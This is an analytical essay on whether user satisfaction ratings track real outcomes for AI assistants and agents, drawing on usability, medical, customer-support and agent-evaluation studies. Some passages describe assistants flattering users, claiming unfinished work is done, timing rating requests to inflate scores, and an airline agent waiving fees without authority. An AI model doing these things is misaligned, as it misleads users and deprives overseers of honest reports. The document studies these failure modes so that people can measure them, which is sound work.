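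A user may see the whole result and still lack the competence to judge it. A French speaker can tell whether an assistant's French email is natural, but someone who knows no French has to go by whether it looks French. Polish makes judging harder, because a wrong answer in fluent prose resembles a right one.

Hornbæk and Law found some evidence that people judge their own results poorly. Six of the studies they analysed measured how well people did and asked them how well they thought they had done. The average correlation between the two was 0.22, not statistically distinguishable from zero, but individual studies ranged from −0.23 to 0.80. The average is a poor guide to any particular task because the range is so wide.

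Even a well-informed user may rate a session highly because somebody else bears the burden. A person planning her own walking holiday will suffer for a badly chosen route, so her interests and the outcome largely coincide. But if an airline's agent waives a fee it had no authority to waive, the customer will be delighted and the airline will lose the money. Less visibly, an employee may be pleased with a report that took ten minutes to produce while three colleagues spend the afternoon checking it. Whether such a session succeeded depends on whose losses of money or time the standard for success includes.

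### Other ways to raise the rating

Satisfaction is more likely to track outcomes when a system has few ways to raise its rating other than doing the task well. A file converter that returns files without comment and doesn't control when the survey appears can do little to raise its rating except convert files properly. A chat assistant can also praise the user's question, claim to have finished, or ask for a rating just after the user says thank you. This is a risk even if nobody trains the assistant on ratings, because a company that tries ten versions and keeps the highest-rated one may be selecting for the ability to please users.

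Doctors can face similar incentives. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute low back pain. The paper gives this as an example of discretionary care, which by definition has limited or no benefit. Patients often ask for such care and tend to be pleased when they get it.

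Users' expectations can change their ratings even if the system's behaviour stays the same. The marketing scholar Richard Oliver proposed in 1980 that people's expectations set a baseline for their satisfaction, which then rises or falls if the result seems better or worse than expected. He called the gap between expectation and perceived result disconfirmation. A translation app that gets nine out of ten dishes on a menu right may delight a tourist who expected many mistakes and annoy one who expected none.

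A payroll clerk who has run the same monthly report with an assistant for a year probably has settled expectations, so a fall in her ratings is worth investigating. If an advertising campaign promises instant refunds, ratings from before and after it are much harder to compare. The system can also lower users' expectations, for instance by warning that an easy job may take several attempts.

Meeting expectations doesn't require granting every request. Fenton and colleagues note that satisfaction rises the more doctors do what patients ask, but that doctors can refuse a request and still keep the patient satisfied by addressing the worry behind it. An assistant that declines to write a risky script might likewise keep the user satisfied by explaining a safer way to do the job.

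How much each condition matters depends on what the score is used for. A randomised comparison of two versions can still be reliable if users' expectations shift, but not if one version is more charming than the other. Training on the score puts the most pressure on the fifth condition.

### Why usability studies disagree

If the conditions are useful, they should help explain why satisfaction has tracked outcomes in some studies but not others. Usability studies are a reasonable first test because they often record both what people achieved and how they felt about it.

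Hornbæk and Law report that Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) found no correlation between effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in one experiment. Hornbæk and Law's own larger analysis found a weak average correlation of 0.164 between effectiveness and satisfaction. In *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, Sauro and Lewis (2009) collected data from 90 usability tests, mostly from companies, with 2,286 users and 1,034 tasks. They found a much stronger correlation of 0.51 between completing a task and satisfaction when users rated each task straight after it, but only 0.24 when users rated the product once at the end of the test.

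Asking about one task at a time seems to help, but less than that gap suggests, because the two figures aren't quite comparable. The 0.51 averages seven ways of grouping the data, and only one of them is possible for end-of-test ratings. Grouped that way, the correlation for after-task ratings is 0.42. Among the 325 people who supplied every measure, the correlation was 0.43 for after-task ratings and 0.35 for end-of-test ratings. Sauro and Lewis think end-of-test ratings also reflect things like past use of the product and opinions of the brand.

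The kind of task probably explains more of the disagreement. Most tasks in the company tests had a definite end, such as filing an expense report or putting paper in a printer. Hornbæk and Law's collection also included writing essays, editing code and drafting privacy rules, where people can finish with a bad result and not know it. Sauro and Lewis make a similar point about errors. Users notice a wrong click because it slows them down, but they may not notice a mistake in the finished work, and standard usability tests turn up far more errors of the first kind. This fits the conditions that users can see the result and are competent to judge it.

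I count one finding as weak evidence against the competence condition. Hornbæk and Law compared simple tasks, such as clicking on objects, with complex ones, such as planning a route, and found that complexity made no significant difference to the correlations. If competence mattered a great deal, we might expect weaker correlations for complex tasks. But only 14 of the 73 studies used highly complex tasks, and a hard problem can have an answer that is easy to check.

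The usability correlations are roughly those the invented example gives for users who notice between a fifth and a half of failures. But we can't infer a noticing rate from a correlation, because random error also lowers correlations. So does a task that nearly everyone completes, since success then hardly varies.

### Customer support with AI suggestions

The best-known field evidence on AI and customer reactions comes from human support workers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 of them as their company introduced an AI assistant that guided them during chats with customers. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had the assistant with those who didn't yet. Workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant.

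Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that customer sentiment rose and that customers were more polite and less likely to ask for a manager. In this case, satisfaction, inferred from how customers behaved, improved along with a measure of the work.

The customer service work at Alibaba studied in *Generative AI in Action* (2026) meets several of the conditions reasonably well. The paper describes it as technical support for businesses, with fairly long and complex conversations. A customer whose software has stopped working can often tell by the end of the chat whether it works again. She also needs it to work, so a pleasant conversation may be little consolation if it doesn't.

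But average customer sentiment and issues resolved per hour can rise together for separate reasons. The assistant might have helped workers find solutions faster and also suggested kinder phrases. The customers who became more cheerful may not have been the ones whose problems got solved, so the result gives a manager little reason to assume that a cheerful chat means a solved problem. Issues resolved per hour is also an incomplete measure of success. The most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly, so productivity can rise while something the customer cares about gets worse.

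Expectations may also matter. According to *Generative AI in Action*, Zhang and Narayandas (2026) found that AI suggestions improved response speed and customer sentiment in online chats, but that the effects varied with what the customer wanted and their earlier experience of chatbots. One possible explanation is that a customer who has just dealt with an unhelpful chatbot reacts differently to the same answer than one who went straight to a person.

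### Two answers from medicine

Medicine is a harder test because two prominent studies seem to disagree. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness* (Doyle et al., 2013) summarised 55 studies and found that better patient experience was consistently associated with safer and more effective care. Patients who reported better experiences tended to have better health, both by their own ratings and when someone else measured it. They were also more likely to take their medicines as prescribed and to use preventive services such as screening and immunisation.

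Fenton and colleagues followed a representative sample of American adults and found the reverse for deaths. They measured 51,946 people's satisfaction in one year and their hospital use and spending in the next. They also had death records for 36,428 of them, covering an average of 3.9 years. After adjusting for age, income, insurance, illness, earlier use of care and other differences, they found that the most satisfied quarter died at a rate 26% higher than the least satisfied quarter. The 95% confidence interval, a range reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 5% to 53% higher.

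The most satisfied patients also cost 8.8% more to treat, their prescription drugs cost 9.1% more, and their odds of hospital admission were 12% higher. Since 3.8% of the whole sample died, the difference in death rates would mean very roughly one extra death per hundred people over four years, if satisfaction or something that leads to it caused the difference.

The distinction between experience and satisfaction doesn't explain the conflict between the two studies very well, because Fenton's measure of satisfaction consisted mostly of questions about experience. Four of its five questions were about how often doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time. The fifth was an overall rating of care from 0 to 10.

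The six conditions explain part of the difference. Patients can observe or help bring about many of the outcomes in Doyle and colleagues' review. A patient who understands what her tablets are for is more likely to take them, so a good explanation could improve both her rating and her health. Doyle and colleagues found only "some evidence" of a link with technical quality and adverse events, which patients are less able to see or judge. Fenton and colleagues also cite a study of vulnerable older patients in which satisfaction was not associated with the technical quality of their care.

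*Elements of patient satisfaction*, a literature review, reports that patients who were more satisfied with their hospital care and discharge planning were less likely to be readmitted within 30 days. The same reasoning applies here, because patients can tell whether anyone explained what to do at home, and a poor explanation could well have consequences within a month.

Deaths over several years fall far short of these conditions. Patients can't see which scan or prescription will eventually harm them, they usually lack the training to judge, and insurance often pays much of the bill. These failures would explain finding no relationship between satisfaction and death, but not a higher death rate among satisfied patients. That would require something that raises both satisfaction and the risk of death. Unnecessary treatment is the obvious candidate, since a doctor who grants a patient's request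 for it may please the patient and also expose them to side effects. This would violate the fifth condition, because the doctor could raise the rating without improving the outcome.

Fenton and colleagues didn't show that this is what happened. Sicker patients may depend more on their doctors and appreciate them more. Excluding people who had either poor self-rated health or at least three chronic diseases strengthened the association to 44%, which counts against that explanation without ruling it out. Risk also didn't climb steadily with satisfaction. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the next two had death rates only 8% and 2% higher, and neither difference was statistically significant.

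Several of the same researchers later noted, in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), that the earlier study included few deaths, which made its estimate imprecise, and that critics thought it might not have adjusted enough for illness. I wouldn't conclude from the earlier study that satisfying patients shortens their lives. A safer conclusion is that high ratings of a doctor's manner are not evidence that the treatment was right. The positive findings are also limited, because when the same person rates both the care and their own health, a cheerful temperament can raise both ratings.

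### Six kinds of work

The conditions explain the usability and medical results better when applied to a particular outcome instead of a whole field. Patients can judge whether a doctor explained the treatment but may be unable to judge the treatment itself. Most work with an AI similarly includes some outcomes the user can judge and others the user can't. The entries below are judgements about typical cases, and details can change them. For example, a programmer can check nearly everything that matters about a script to rename her own files, but not about a change to a hospital's payment system.

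A user can see whether code passes its tests, but hidden bugs may surface months later and become a problem for colleagues. A less obvious problem in tutoring is that a student may enjoy a lesson more when the tutor does the hard part. Creative writing comes closest to meeting the conditions when the user is also the intended reader. If she means to sell the story, her satisfaction is a weaker guide to whether strangers will want to read it.

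| Work | Can see the result | In time for the rating | Can judge it | Bears the costs | Rating hard to inflate | Expectations stable | Sensible use of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Partly | Partly | Often | Partly | Partly | No, they rise as tools improve | Judge effort and communication; use tests and review for correctness |
| Customer service | Often not | Sometimes | Usually, once visible | Partly | No | Mostly | Judge clarity and courtesy; check the company's records for completion |
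| Medical questions | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Partly | No | Varies with what the patient hopes to hear | Judge whether the explanation was clear; use expert review for accuracy |
| Tutoring | Partly | Rarely | Rarely | Mostly | No | Partly | Judge motivation; test later what the student can do alone |
| Creative writing | Yes | Usually | Yes, for their own taste | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Give it heavy weight for private use; ask other readers if the work is for them |
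| Personal advice | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Often shared with others | No | Partly | Judge whether the user felt understood; ask again after they have acted |

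## How to ask users, and what their answers leave out

A tutoring company that wants to know whether its assistant motivates students has to write a question about motivation, choose when to ask it, and rely on whoever replies. The wording, the timing and the mix of respondents can each affect the score as much as a real change in the assistant would.

### Satisfied, confident or useful

Imai and colleagues tested whether users' answers to common rating questions reflect how much effort a session took. The first set of sessions came from Collaborative Gym, a research platform where people worked with agents built on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents could search, run code and edit a shared document. Users planned trips (112 sessions), analysed tables of data (69) or wrote up related research for a paper (47). The main analysis covers the 184 of these sessions that ended with a finished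 piece of work. In the second set, of 42 sessions, university students used GPT-5.1 to form a hypothesis about a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, test it in Python and submit a chart with a short interpretation.

A language model scored each finished piece from 1 to 5 against a rubric for its task. The researchers measured the cost of the interaction in tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models process:

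$$C = \text{user tokens} + 0.5 \times \text{agent tokens}$$

The measure counts a session's cost as the number of tokens the user writes plus half the number they receive, because people usually read faster than they write. A user who writes 400 tokens and receives 3,000 has a cost of 1,900. Like PARADISE, the measure puts quality and cost on a common scale and subtracts cost from quality. The result is called the session's productivity.

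Among travel plans with the top quality score, measured user effort ranged from 854 to 60,324, a factor of about 70. Effort also varied widely among sessions whose users rated the outcome the same, so a rating of the result doesn't measure how much work the user put in.

If users mark a session down for the effort it took, sessions that took more effort should get lower ratings than equally good ones that took less. Imai and colleagues tested this with partial correlations, which estimate how two variables are related when a third (here, quality) is held fixed.

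| Sessions | What users rated | Correlation with quality | Correlation with cost, quality held fixed | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Gym | Quality of the outcome | +0.14 | −0.04 | 155 |
| Collaborative Gym | Communication | −0.09 | −0.14 | 41 |
| Collaborative Gym | Satisfaction | +0.03 | −0.24 | 184 |
| Charts | Speed | −0.02 | −0.07 | 42 |
| Charts | Usefulness | −0.05 | +0.13 | 42 |
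| Charts | Confidence in the result | 0.00 | +0.41 | 42 |

Only the correlations for satisfaction and confidence were statistically significant, and they had opposite signs. Imai and colleagues suggest that people asked about satisfaction treat a long session as a bad experience, while people asked about confidence treat it as an investment. The students may also have spent some of the extra time checking their work, which would justify confidence, but their confidence was unrelated to quality.

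A user can honestly give different answers about confidence, satisfaction and usefulness for the same session. Suppose an accountant spends two hours using an AI assistant to fix a spreadsheet. She is confident in the result because she checked every formula, dissatisfied because she expected the job to take twenty minutes, and still finds the assistant useful because the job would have taken her a day alone. A company deciding whether to renew its subscription mostly needs her answer about usefulness, while a designer looking for tedious steps needs the one about satisfaction. Her confidence matters if she is about to send the spreadsheet to a client without another check.

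The different ratings tend to rise and fall together. Among the students, usefulness had a correlation of 0.67 with speed and 0.56 with confidence. But the questions aren't interchangeable, because a redesign that lengthens sessions could lower a team's score under one wording and raise it under the other.

Ratings of the result can miss effort, so it makes sense to ask users about effort directly, for instance how often they had to correct the assistant. Imai and colleagues found that users repaired misunderstandings 0.22 times per session in the most productive quarter of sessions and 0.83 times in the least productive quarter. Part of that gap follows from how productivity was defined, because unproductive sessions are longer and leave more room for repairs. But agents asked questions to clarify or redirect the work about 1.8 times per session in both groups, even though the productive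 sessions had roughly half as many turns.

With 42 ratings, a rough 95% confidence interval for the confidence figure runs from 0.12 to 0.64. The interval for communication runs from −0.43 to +0.18, so users may have penalised cost as much in their communication ratings as in their satisfaction ratings. Nobody in either set answered both the satisfaction and confidence questions, so differences in the tasks or the people could explain part of the contrast. Comparisons within each set are safer, such as confidence against speed among the same students.

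The quality scores are also uncertain. Two of the researchers scored a subset of the work themselves, and their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.68 for Collaborative Gym and 0.74 for the charts. The agreement is decent, but the rubric may not match what the user wanted. A travel plan needs a named restaurant for every meal to score 5, so a traveller who prefers to wander could be very happy with a plan that scores 3. The near-zero correlations between ratings and quality therefore don't prove that users misjudged their results.

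### At the end of the session or a week later

Users surveyed at the end of a session have the details fresh in mind, but their overall judgement still isn't a simple average of what happened. In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues had people hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for 30 more while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

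People judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its last one, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Psychologists call this the peak-end effect. A simple model of it averages the two moments. Suppose a user's annoyance stays at 6 out of 10 throughout a ten-minute session. The peak and the end are both 6, so the model predicts a remembered annoyance of 6. If the assistant then spends another five minutes tidying up while her annoyance sits at 2, the prediction falls to 4, even though she has endured more annoyance in total.

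Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, found a pattern consistent with this effect in about 2,100 rated conversations. Satisfaction was highest when a steady conversation followed a poor first reply, and lowest when abrupt jumps between topics followed a good one. However, the conversations that recovered may simply be the ones in which users finally got what they came for, and the ending deserves extra weight if that is when the problem gets solved.

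Asking users days later can reveal consequences they couldn't see at the time, as long as any failure would have shown by then. By Friday, the airline customer will know that she had no seat on Thursday's flight.

Waiting to ask doesn't help with failures that stay hidden for longer, like the failed photo backup. It also makes it harder to learn which reply annoyed a user or how long she spent correcting it, because she'll have forgotten much of this and the peak-end effect will still shape what she remembers. Later events can also affect her answer. Someone who asked for interview advice and got the job may rate the advice highly even if it was bad.

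The most informative design is to ask the same people the same question twice. Suppose 80 of 100 people are satisfied at the end of the session. A week later, 15 of those 80 have become dissatisfied and 5 of the other 20 have become satisfied. The satisfaction rate has dropped only ten points, to 70%, but 20 people have changed their minds. The 15 who became dissatisfied are the ones to contact first, since many of them have probably found a fault they hadn't noticed when they first answered.

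If different people answer the two surveys, the company can't tell whether opinions changed or whether the second survey attracted people with complaints.

### Who answers

Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 sessions and 80% of them satisfy the user. Of the 8,000 satisfied users, 2% answer the survey, which gives 160 replies. Of the 2,000 dissatisfied users, 6% answer, which gives 120. The company sees 160 satisfied replies out of 280 and reports that 57% of users are satisfied.

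More sessions won't remove this bias. They would only shrink the margin of error around the same wrong answer, from about six percentage points with 280 replies to about two with 2,800.

The distortion has a simple form. Let s be the true share of satisfied users, m the measured share, and r_S and r_D the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Then

$$\frac{m}{1-m} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{r_S}{r_D}$$

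In the example, the true ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users is 4 to 1. Satisfied users respond at a third of the rate of dissatisfied ones, so the measured ratio is 4 to 3, which means 57% of respondents are satisfied. If both groups responded at the same rate, the company would get the right answer however low that rate was.

Now suppose the company moves its survey to appear just after a user types "thanks". Satisfied users start responding at 4% instead of 2%, and nothing else changes. The company now gets 320 satisfied replies and 120 dissatisfied ones, so measured satisfaction rises from 57% to 73%. If the company had updated the assistant that week, it might wrongly credit the update for the increase.

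The same change can hide a real decline. If true satisfaction falls from 80% to 70% while the survey moves, the company gets 280 satisfied replies and 180 dissatisfied ones, so measured satisfaction rises to 61%.

A company can't correct for this from the replies alone, because it doesn't know the two response rates. True satisfaction could be anywhere from 1.6%, if all 9,720 silent users were unhappy, to 98.8%, if they were all happy.

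It can learn much more by picking 300 of the silent users at random and trying hard to reach them, perhaps with a small payment. In this example, about 81% of them would be satisfied, with a margin of about 4.5 points. Weighting that figure by the 97.2% of users who were silent, and the original 57% by the 2.8% who replied, gives the correct 80%. If only half of the 300 answer, the result again depends partly on who chose to respond.

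Adjusting the replies to match the mix of countries or tasks among all users is cheaper, but it works only if happy and unhappy users within each group respond equally often. Dissatisfied users may also close the window before the survey appears. Asking for ratings partway through some randomly chosen sessions would reach a few of them.

Randomly assigning users to two versions of an assistant removes differences in who the users are, but it doesn't guarantee equal response rates. A version that apologises warmly after a mistake might keep unhappy users in the chat long enough to fill in the form, and so get a lower score than a version that drives them away. Response rates should therefore appear next to every satisfaction figure. A sudden change in the rate is a warning that the mix of people responding may have changed, though the mix can also change while the rate stays level.

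### Estimating satisfaction from the conversation

A company that hears from under 3% of its users might prefer to estimate satisfaction from the record of every session. In *Learning from interaction with Microsoft Copilot (web)*, Microsoft describes a method called SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User Satisfaction Rubrics) that does this with a language model. The model first extracts the reasons for users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from what they said in those conversations. It then condenses the reasons into ten signs of satisfaction, such as praise for an answer, and ten of dissatisfaction, such as open frustration or a switch of topic after a mistake. Finally, it scores new conversations against both lists.

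*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes a prompt for this last step, which tells the model to check the conversation against each numbered sign, list the ones that match, and give a verdict, a confidence level and a one-sentence reason. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) instead subtracts a dissatisfaction score from a satisfaction score, which gives each conversation a score between −100 and 100. A score near zero is hard to interpret, because a user who praises one answer and complains about the next could get the same score as one who shows no feeling.

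On Copilot conversations, SPUR reached a weighted F1 score of 77.4 out of 100. F1 combines how often a method's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds, and the weighted version averages the scores for satisfied and dissatisfied conversations according to how common each is. Asking GPT-4 to judge without the lists scored 74.1, so the lists added only a little accuracy, but they let a developer see why a conversation was rated as it was. An openly available preference model of the sort used to train assistants scored 17.8. Microsoft attributes this to such models learning from other people's judgements, which may differ from the user's.

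The test covered only conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. People who give ratings may also be more expressive in their messages, which would make their satisfaction easier to infer than that of people who don't. An estimate can fill in the missing ratings only if users who write similar messages feel much the same whether or not they gave a rating.

SPUR has also scored lower on other dialogues. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) adapted it to recognise neutral users as well and tested it on three other collections, where its results ranged from 32.1 to 67.1 across the reported measures. Part of the drop is due to the added category, since three categories are harder to tell apart than two.

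Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, compared several methods of estimating user satisfaction against student annotators' scores for 112 coding conversations. Language models prompted to act as judges overestimated satisfaction, and SPUR's scores were biased too. But the annotators were reading other people's conversations and deliberately gave more weight to how each one ended, so the comparison doesn't show whether the methods or the annotators were closer to what the users felt.

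Outside readers can find it difficult to judge from a conversation alone whether the user was satisfied. Gooding and Grefenstette cite a large study of ChatGPT use in which a text-based classifier agreed only marginally with people's satisfaction ratings. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on that study, the human annotators also barely agreed with one another about the quality of an interaction, with a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement.

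Gooding and Grefenstette's own method, TRACE, measures how a conversation develops rather than what people say in it. It converts each turn into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then measures how far each turn moves from the one before, how much the assistant repeats itself, how long the pauses are, and how far the conversation drifts from the user's goal. A statistical model learns which combinations of these measurements go with high ratings.

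TRACE was tested on 5,423 pairs of conversations with different ratings, all from people whose conversations weren't in its training data. Guessing would pick the higher-rated conversation half the time. TRACE picked it 68.2% of the time and a language model reading the full transcript picked it 70.0% of the time, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Combining them raised the figure to 80.2%, which was possible because the two methods disagreed on 38.7% of pairs.

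TRACE was more accurate in creative work and brainstorming (74.4% against 67.5%), and the language model was more accurate in accessibility support (75.1% against 70.6%), where Gooding and Grefenstette think users state their satisfaction more openly. Accuracy varied a lot from person to person, with a standard deviation of 16 to 20 points. A company would also have trouble reproducing all of the method, because several of the measures depend on participants having written down their goal for each conversation, which few customers do.

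A third approach looks for dissatisfaction in the user's next message. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Their labels are better than an outsider's guesses, but they cover only 107 conversations. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% followed a reply the user had marked.

Accuracy would be misleading here, since a program that labelled every user satisfied would be right 82.2% of the time and find no dissatisfaction. Saito and colleagues instead report the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly the share of flagged messages that follow a dissatisfying reply, averaged over looser and stricter flagging. Random flagging would score 17.8%. The best method that used only the user's next message scored 33.1%, so about two flags in three would be false alarms. The same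 method scored 32.0% when it read only the assistant's reply, so the user's reaction added almost nothing.

A change in how a user writes may reveal more than the message itself. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, then replied "SHORTER", which could be irritation or an ordinary instruction. When Saito and colleagues used a method that looks for unusual messages, including the user's previous message raised its best score from 22.7% to 32.8%. These methods are still better for choosing which conversations a person should read than for deciding whether a particular user was unhappy.

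### What return visits can show

Companies also infer satisfaction from behaviour such as long sessions and return visits. This is easy and covers every user, but people often do things they would prefer not to do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest would rather somebody moved the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right to refill it.

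Their model concerns people who scroll through a stream of posts or videos. Each user has an impulsive side, which reacts to the current item, and a considered side, which weighs up the whole visit. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered side's preferences as what the person really wants. Four quantities matter:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the considered side while it is still interested.
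- W is the value of whatever else the person could be doing in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered side still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive side into consuming another one regardless.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the considered side is interested. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v̄ − W more than the alternative. In the second, the considered side has had enough, but the impulsive side keeps going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes time worth W. The expected number of items T and the expected net value S are therefore

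$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The person's considered side determines whether they visit at all, so if the net value would be negative, they stay away and both quantities are zero.

For a worked example, let v̄ be 2 and W be 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
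| Stays interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Two different changes to a service can each lengthen a visit from five items to nine. One nearly doubles the value the user gets from it and the other removes most of that value, but a company that records only session length would see the same improvement. If the company keeps making the content harder to stop consuming, visits lengthen until the user gets nothing from them, and if it goes slightly further, she quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why the heaviest users of a service are often the ones who announce that they are deleting their accounts.

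More temptation isn't always bad, because tempting content can also be better. Suppose v̄ equals 2 + p, so value and temptation rise together. Net value then climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as visits lengthen to around six items, then falls, reaching zero at about 14.5 items. Session length is therefore a good guide to net value only up to the peak, and you can't tell from session length alone where the peak is.

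Return visits are somewhat better evidence than long visits in this model, because the user's considered side chooses whether to come back. But coming back shows only that the user expects a visit to be worth more than nothing, so users who get 9 and users who get 1 both return. The evidence is weaker still if people open the app out of habit, or if their employer has paid for one assistant and offers no alternative.

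Unlike with a stream of videos, a long session with an AI assistant may also mean that the work is going badly. Zhang and colleagues found that as coding conversations got longer, estimated satisfaction fell and more of the user's requests were about fixing bugs. Imai and colleagues found that costlier sessions tended to produce better summaries of related research (a correlation of +0.55) but worse charts (−0.48). A company would have to know which kind of work its users were doing before it could tell whether longer sessions were a good sign.

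Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of other data can help a company work out what kind of content it has. For an assistant, that could mean asking a random sample of frequent users whether they'd like to use it more, less or about as much as they do now.

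## How to test satisfaction against outcomes

Surveys, conversation records and return visits give a team some idea of how users feel. To learn whether those feelings are related to success, the team has to find out what happened in some of the sessions.

### From a sample of sessions to an answer

Suppose an airline wants to use its customers' ratings to choose between versions of its booking agent. It could test the ratings in seven steps:

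1. Write down the decision and the standard for success. Here, a session succeeds if the booking system ends up holding what the customer asked for.
2. Draw a random sample from all sessions, including those nobody rated. Try to get a rating for each, because customers who volunteer ratings may differ from the rest.
3. Obtain a verifiable outcome for every sampled session. Whoever checks the booking shouldn't see the rating.
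4. Choose a cut-off for "satisfied", such as 5 out of 7, before seeing any outcomes. Then cross-tabulate, which means counting the satisfied successes, satisfied failures, dissatisfied successes and dissatisfied failures.
5. Compare the satisfied-but-failed rate with the base failure rate.
6. Measure how well the full range of ratings separates successes from failures.
7. Repeat the last three steps for each type of task, and test the score separately for each decision it will serve.

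The comparison in step 5 is unreliable with few sessions. If 30 of 100 satisfied sessions failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%, so the airline couldn't tell whether it differed from a base rate of 35%.

Step 6 matters because a cut-off discards information. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher rating, with ties counting as half. For example, if three successes have ratings of 7, 5 and 4, and two failures have ratings of 6 and 4, there are six pairs. The success has the higher rating in three, the lower rating in two and the same rating in one, so the AUC is 3.5/6, or 0.58. The AUC is 0.5 on average when ratings carry no information about success, and 1 when every success is rated above every failure.

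Mixing task types can make a useless rating look informative. Suppose an airline's agent handles 1,000 questions about seats and 1,000 requests for refunds, and succeeds with 95% of the first and 40% of the second. Customers are satisfied with 90% of the seat sessions and 50% of the refund sessions, whether or not the agent succeeded. When the two types are pooled, 24.6% of satisfied sessions fail, compared with 32.5% of all sessions. Yet within each type, satisfied and dissatisfied sessions fail equally often. The pooled rating predicts failure only because it is correlated with the type of request, which the airline already knows.

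Each use of the score also needs its own test. The airline could test it for monitoring by checking whether average ratings fell in the weeks when the success rate did. To test it for choosing between versions, the airline needs many pairs of versions, because it can't tell from sessions with only one version, however many there are, whether a higher-rated version is better. To test it for training, the airline has to check outcomes again afterward, because the old agent's sessions can't show what the new one has learned to do.

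### What happened with 25 agents

*GAUGE* follows most of these steps on a larger scale. Bodhwani and colleagues ran 14 language models from six companies at two settings of randomness, which gave 25 usable configurations. The agents had about 3,700 conversations about shop and airline tasks.

They also ran one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 12 configurations, four of which they deliberately weakened by limiting some to very short replies and others to a few steps. Three people then rated 150 conversations without knowing the outcome or which agent they were reading. These conversations appear to come from the 12 configurations, because the paper lists the panel's average rating for each one.

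The published counts are enough to build the table from step 4:

| Panel's rating | Succeeded | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied (5 or more out of 7) | 17 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied | 47 | 63 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 64 | 86 | 57.3% |

The 57.5% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 40 satisfied conversations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 71%. The AUC is stronger evidence because it uses all 150 conversations. It was 0.44, with a rough interval from 0.35 to 0.53, so the ratings are unlikely to have been useful for predicting outcomes.

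The panel also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would come back, and none of these ratings correlated with success more strongly than 0.17 in either direction, so the wording of the question doesn't explain the result. Careless rating doesn't explain it either, because the three raters agreed well with one another.

One crippled configuration had to stop after six steps. It completed none of its tasks, yet the panel gave it an average of 4.64 out of 7, the second-highest of the 12. Each reply looked helpful, and the conversation ended before the agent made the change. But the panel gave the other three crippled configurations the three lowest averages. All three had tight limits on reply length, which can cut a message off mid-sentence, where any reader would notice. The panel seems to have lowered its ratings only for damage that was visible in the replies.

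### A judge that can see the work

Bodhwani and colleagues also had language models rate the conversations, once as a shopper and once as a supervisor. The shopper saw only what a customer would see. The supervisor also saw the task and the agent's actions, and prioritized company policy and whether the agent had solved the problem.

| Rater | Conversations | Base failure rate | Failure rate when satisfied | AUC |
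|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 150, stratified | 57.3% | 57.5% | 0.44 |
| Model as shopper | About 3,700 | 40.2% | 32.7% | 0.49 |
| Model as supervisor | About 3,700 | 40.2% | 20.0% | 0.73 |

The risk of failure was half as high when the supervisor approved. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to the supervisor's access to evidence. Model ability can't be the reason, because the same models played both supervisor and shopper. But the two roles had different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evidence. The shopper's row shows why step 6 is worth doing. The shopper's approval looks mildly informative at the chosen cut-off, but across the whole scale its ratings separated successes from failures no better than guessing.

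Even a judge with more evidence is no substitute for checking the outcome. In the comparison with the human panel, 30 (47.6%) of the 63 conversations that the Claude Opus 4.8 supervisor approved had failed.

The supervisor ranked the 25 agents in nearly the same order as their success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But most of that agreement came from telling strong agents from weak ones. It got 27 of the 87 pairs of agents with similar success rates wrong, an error rate of 31%. The 95% interval for that rate is wide, from 11.6% to 50%, because many of the pairs share a model.

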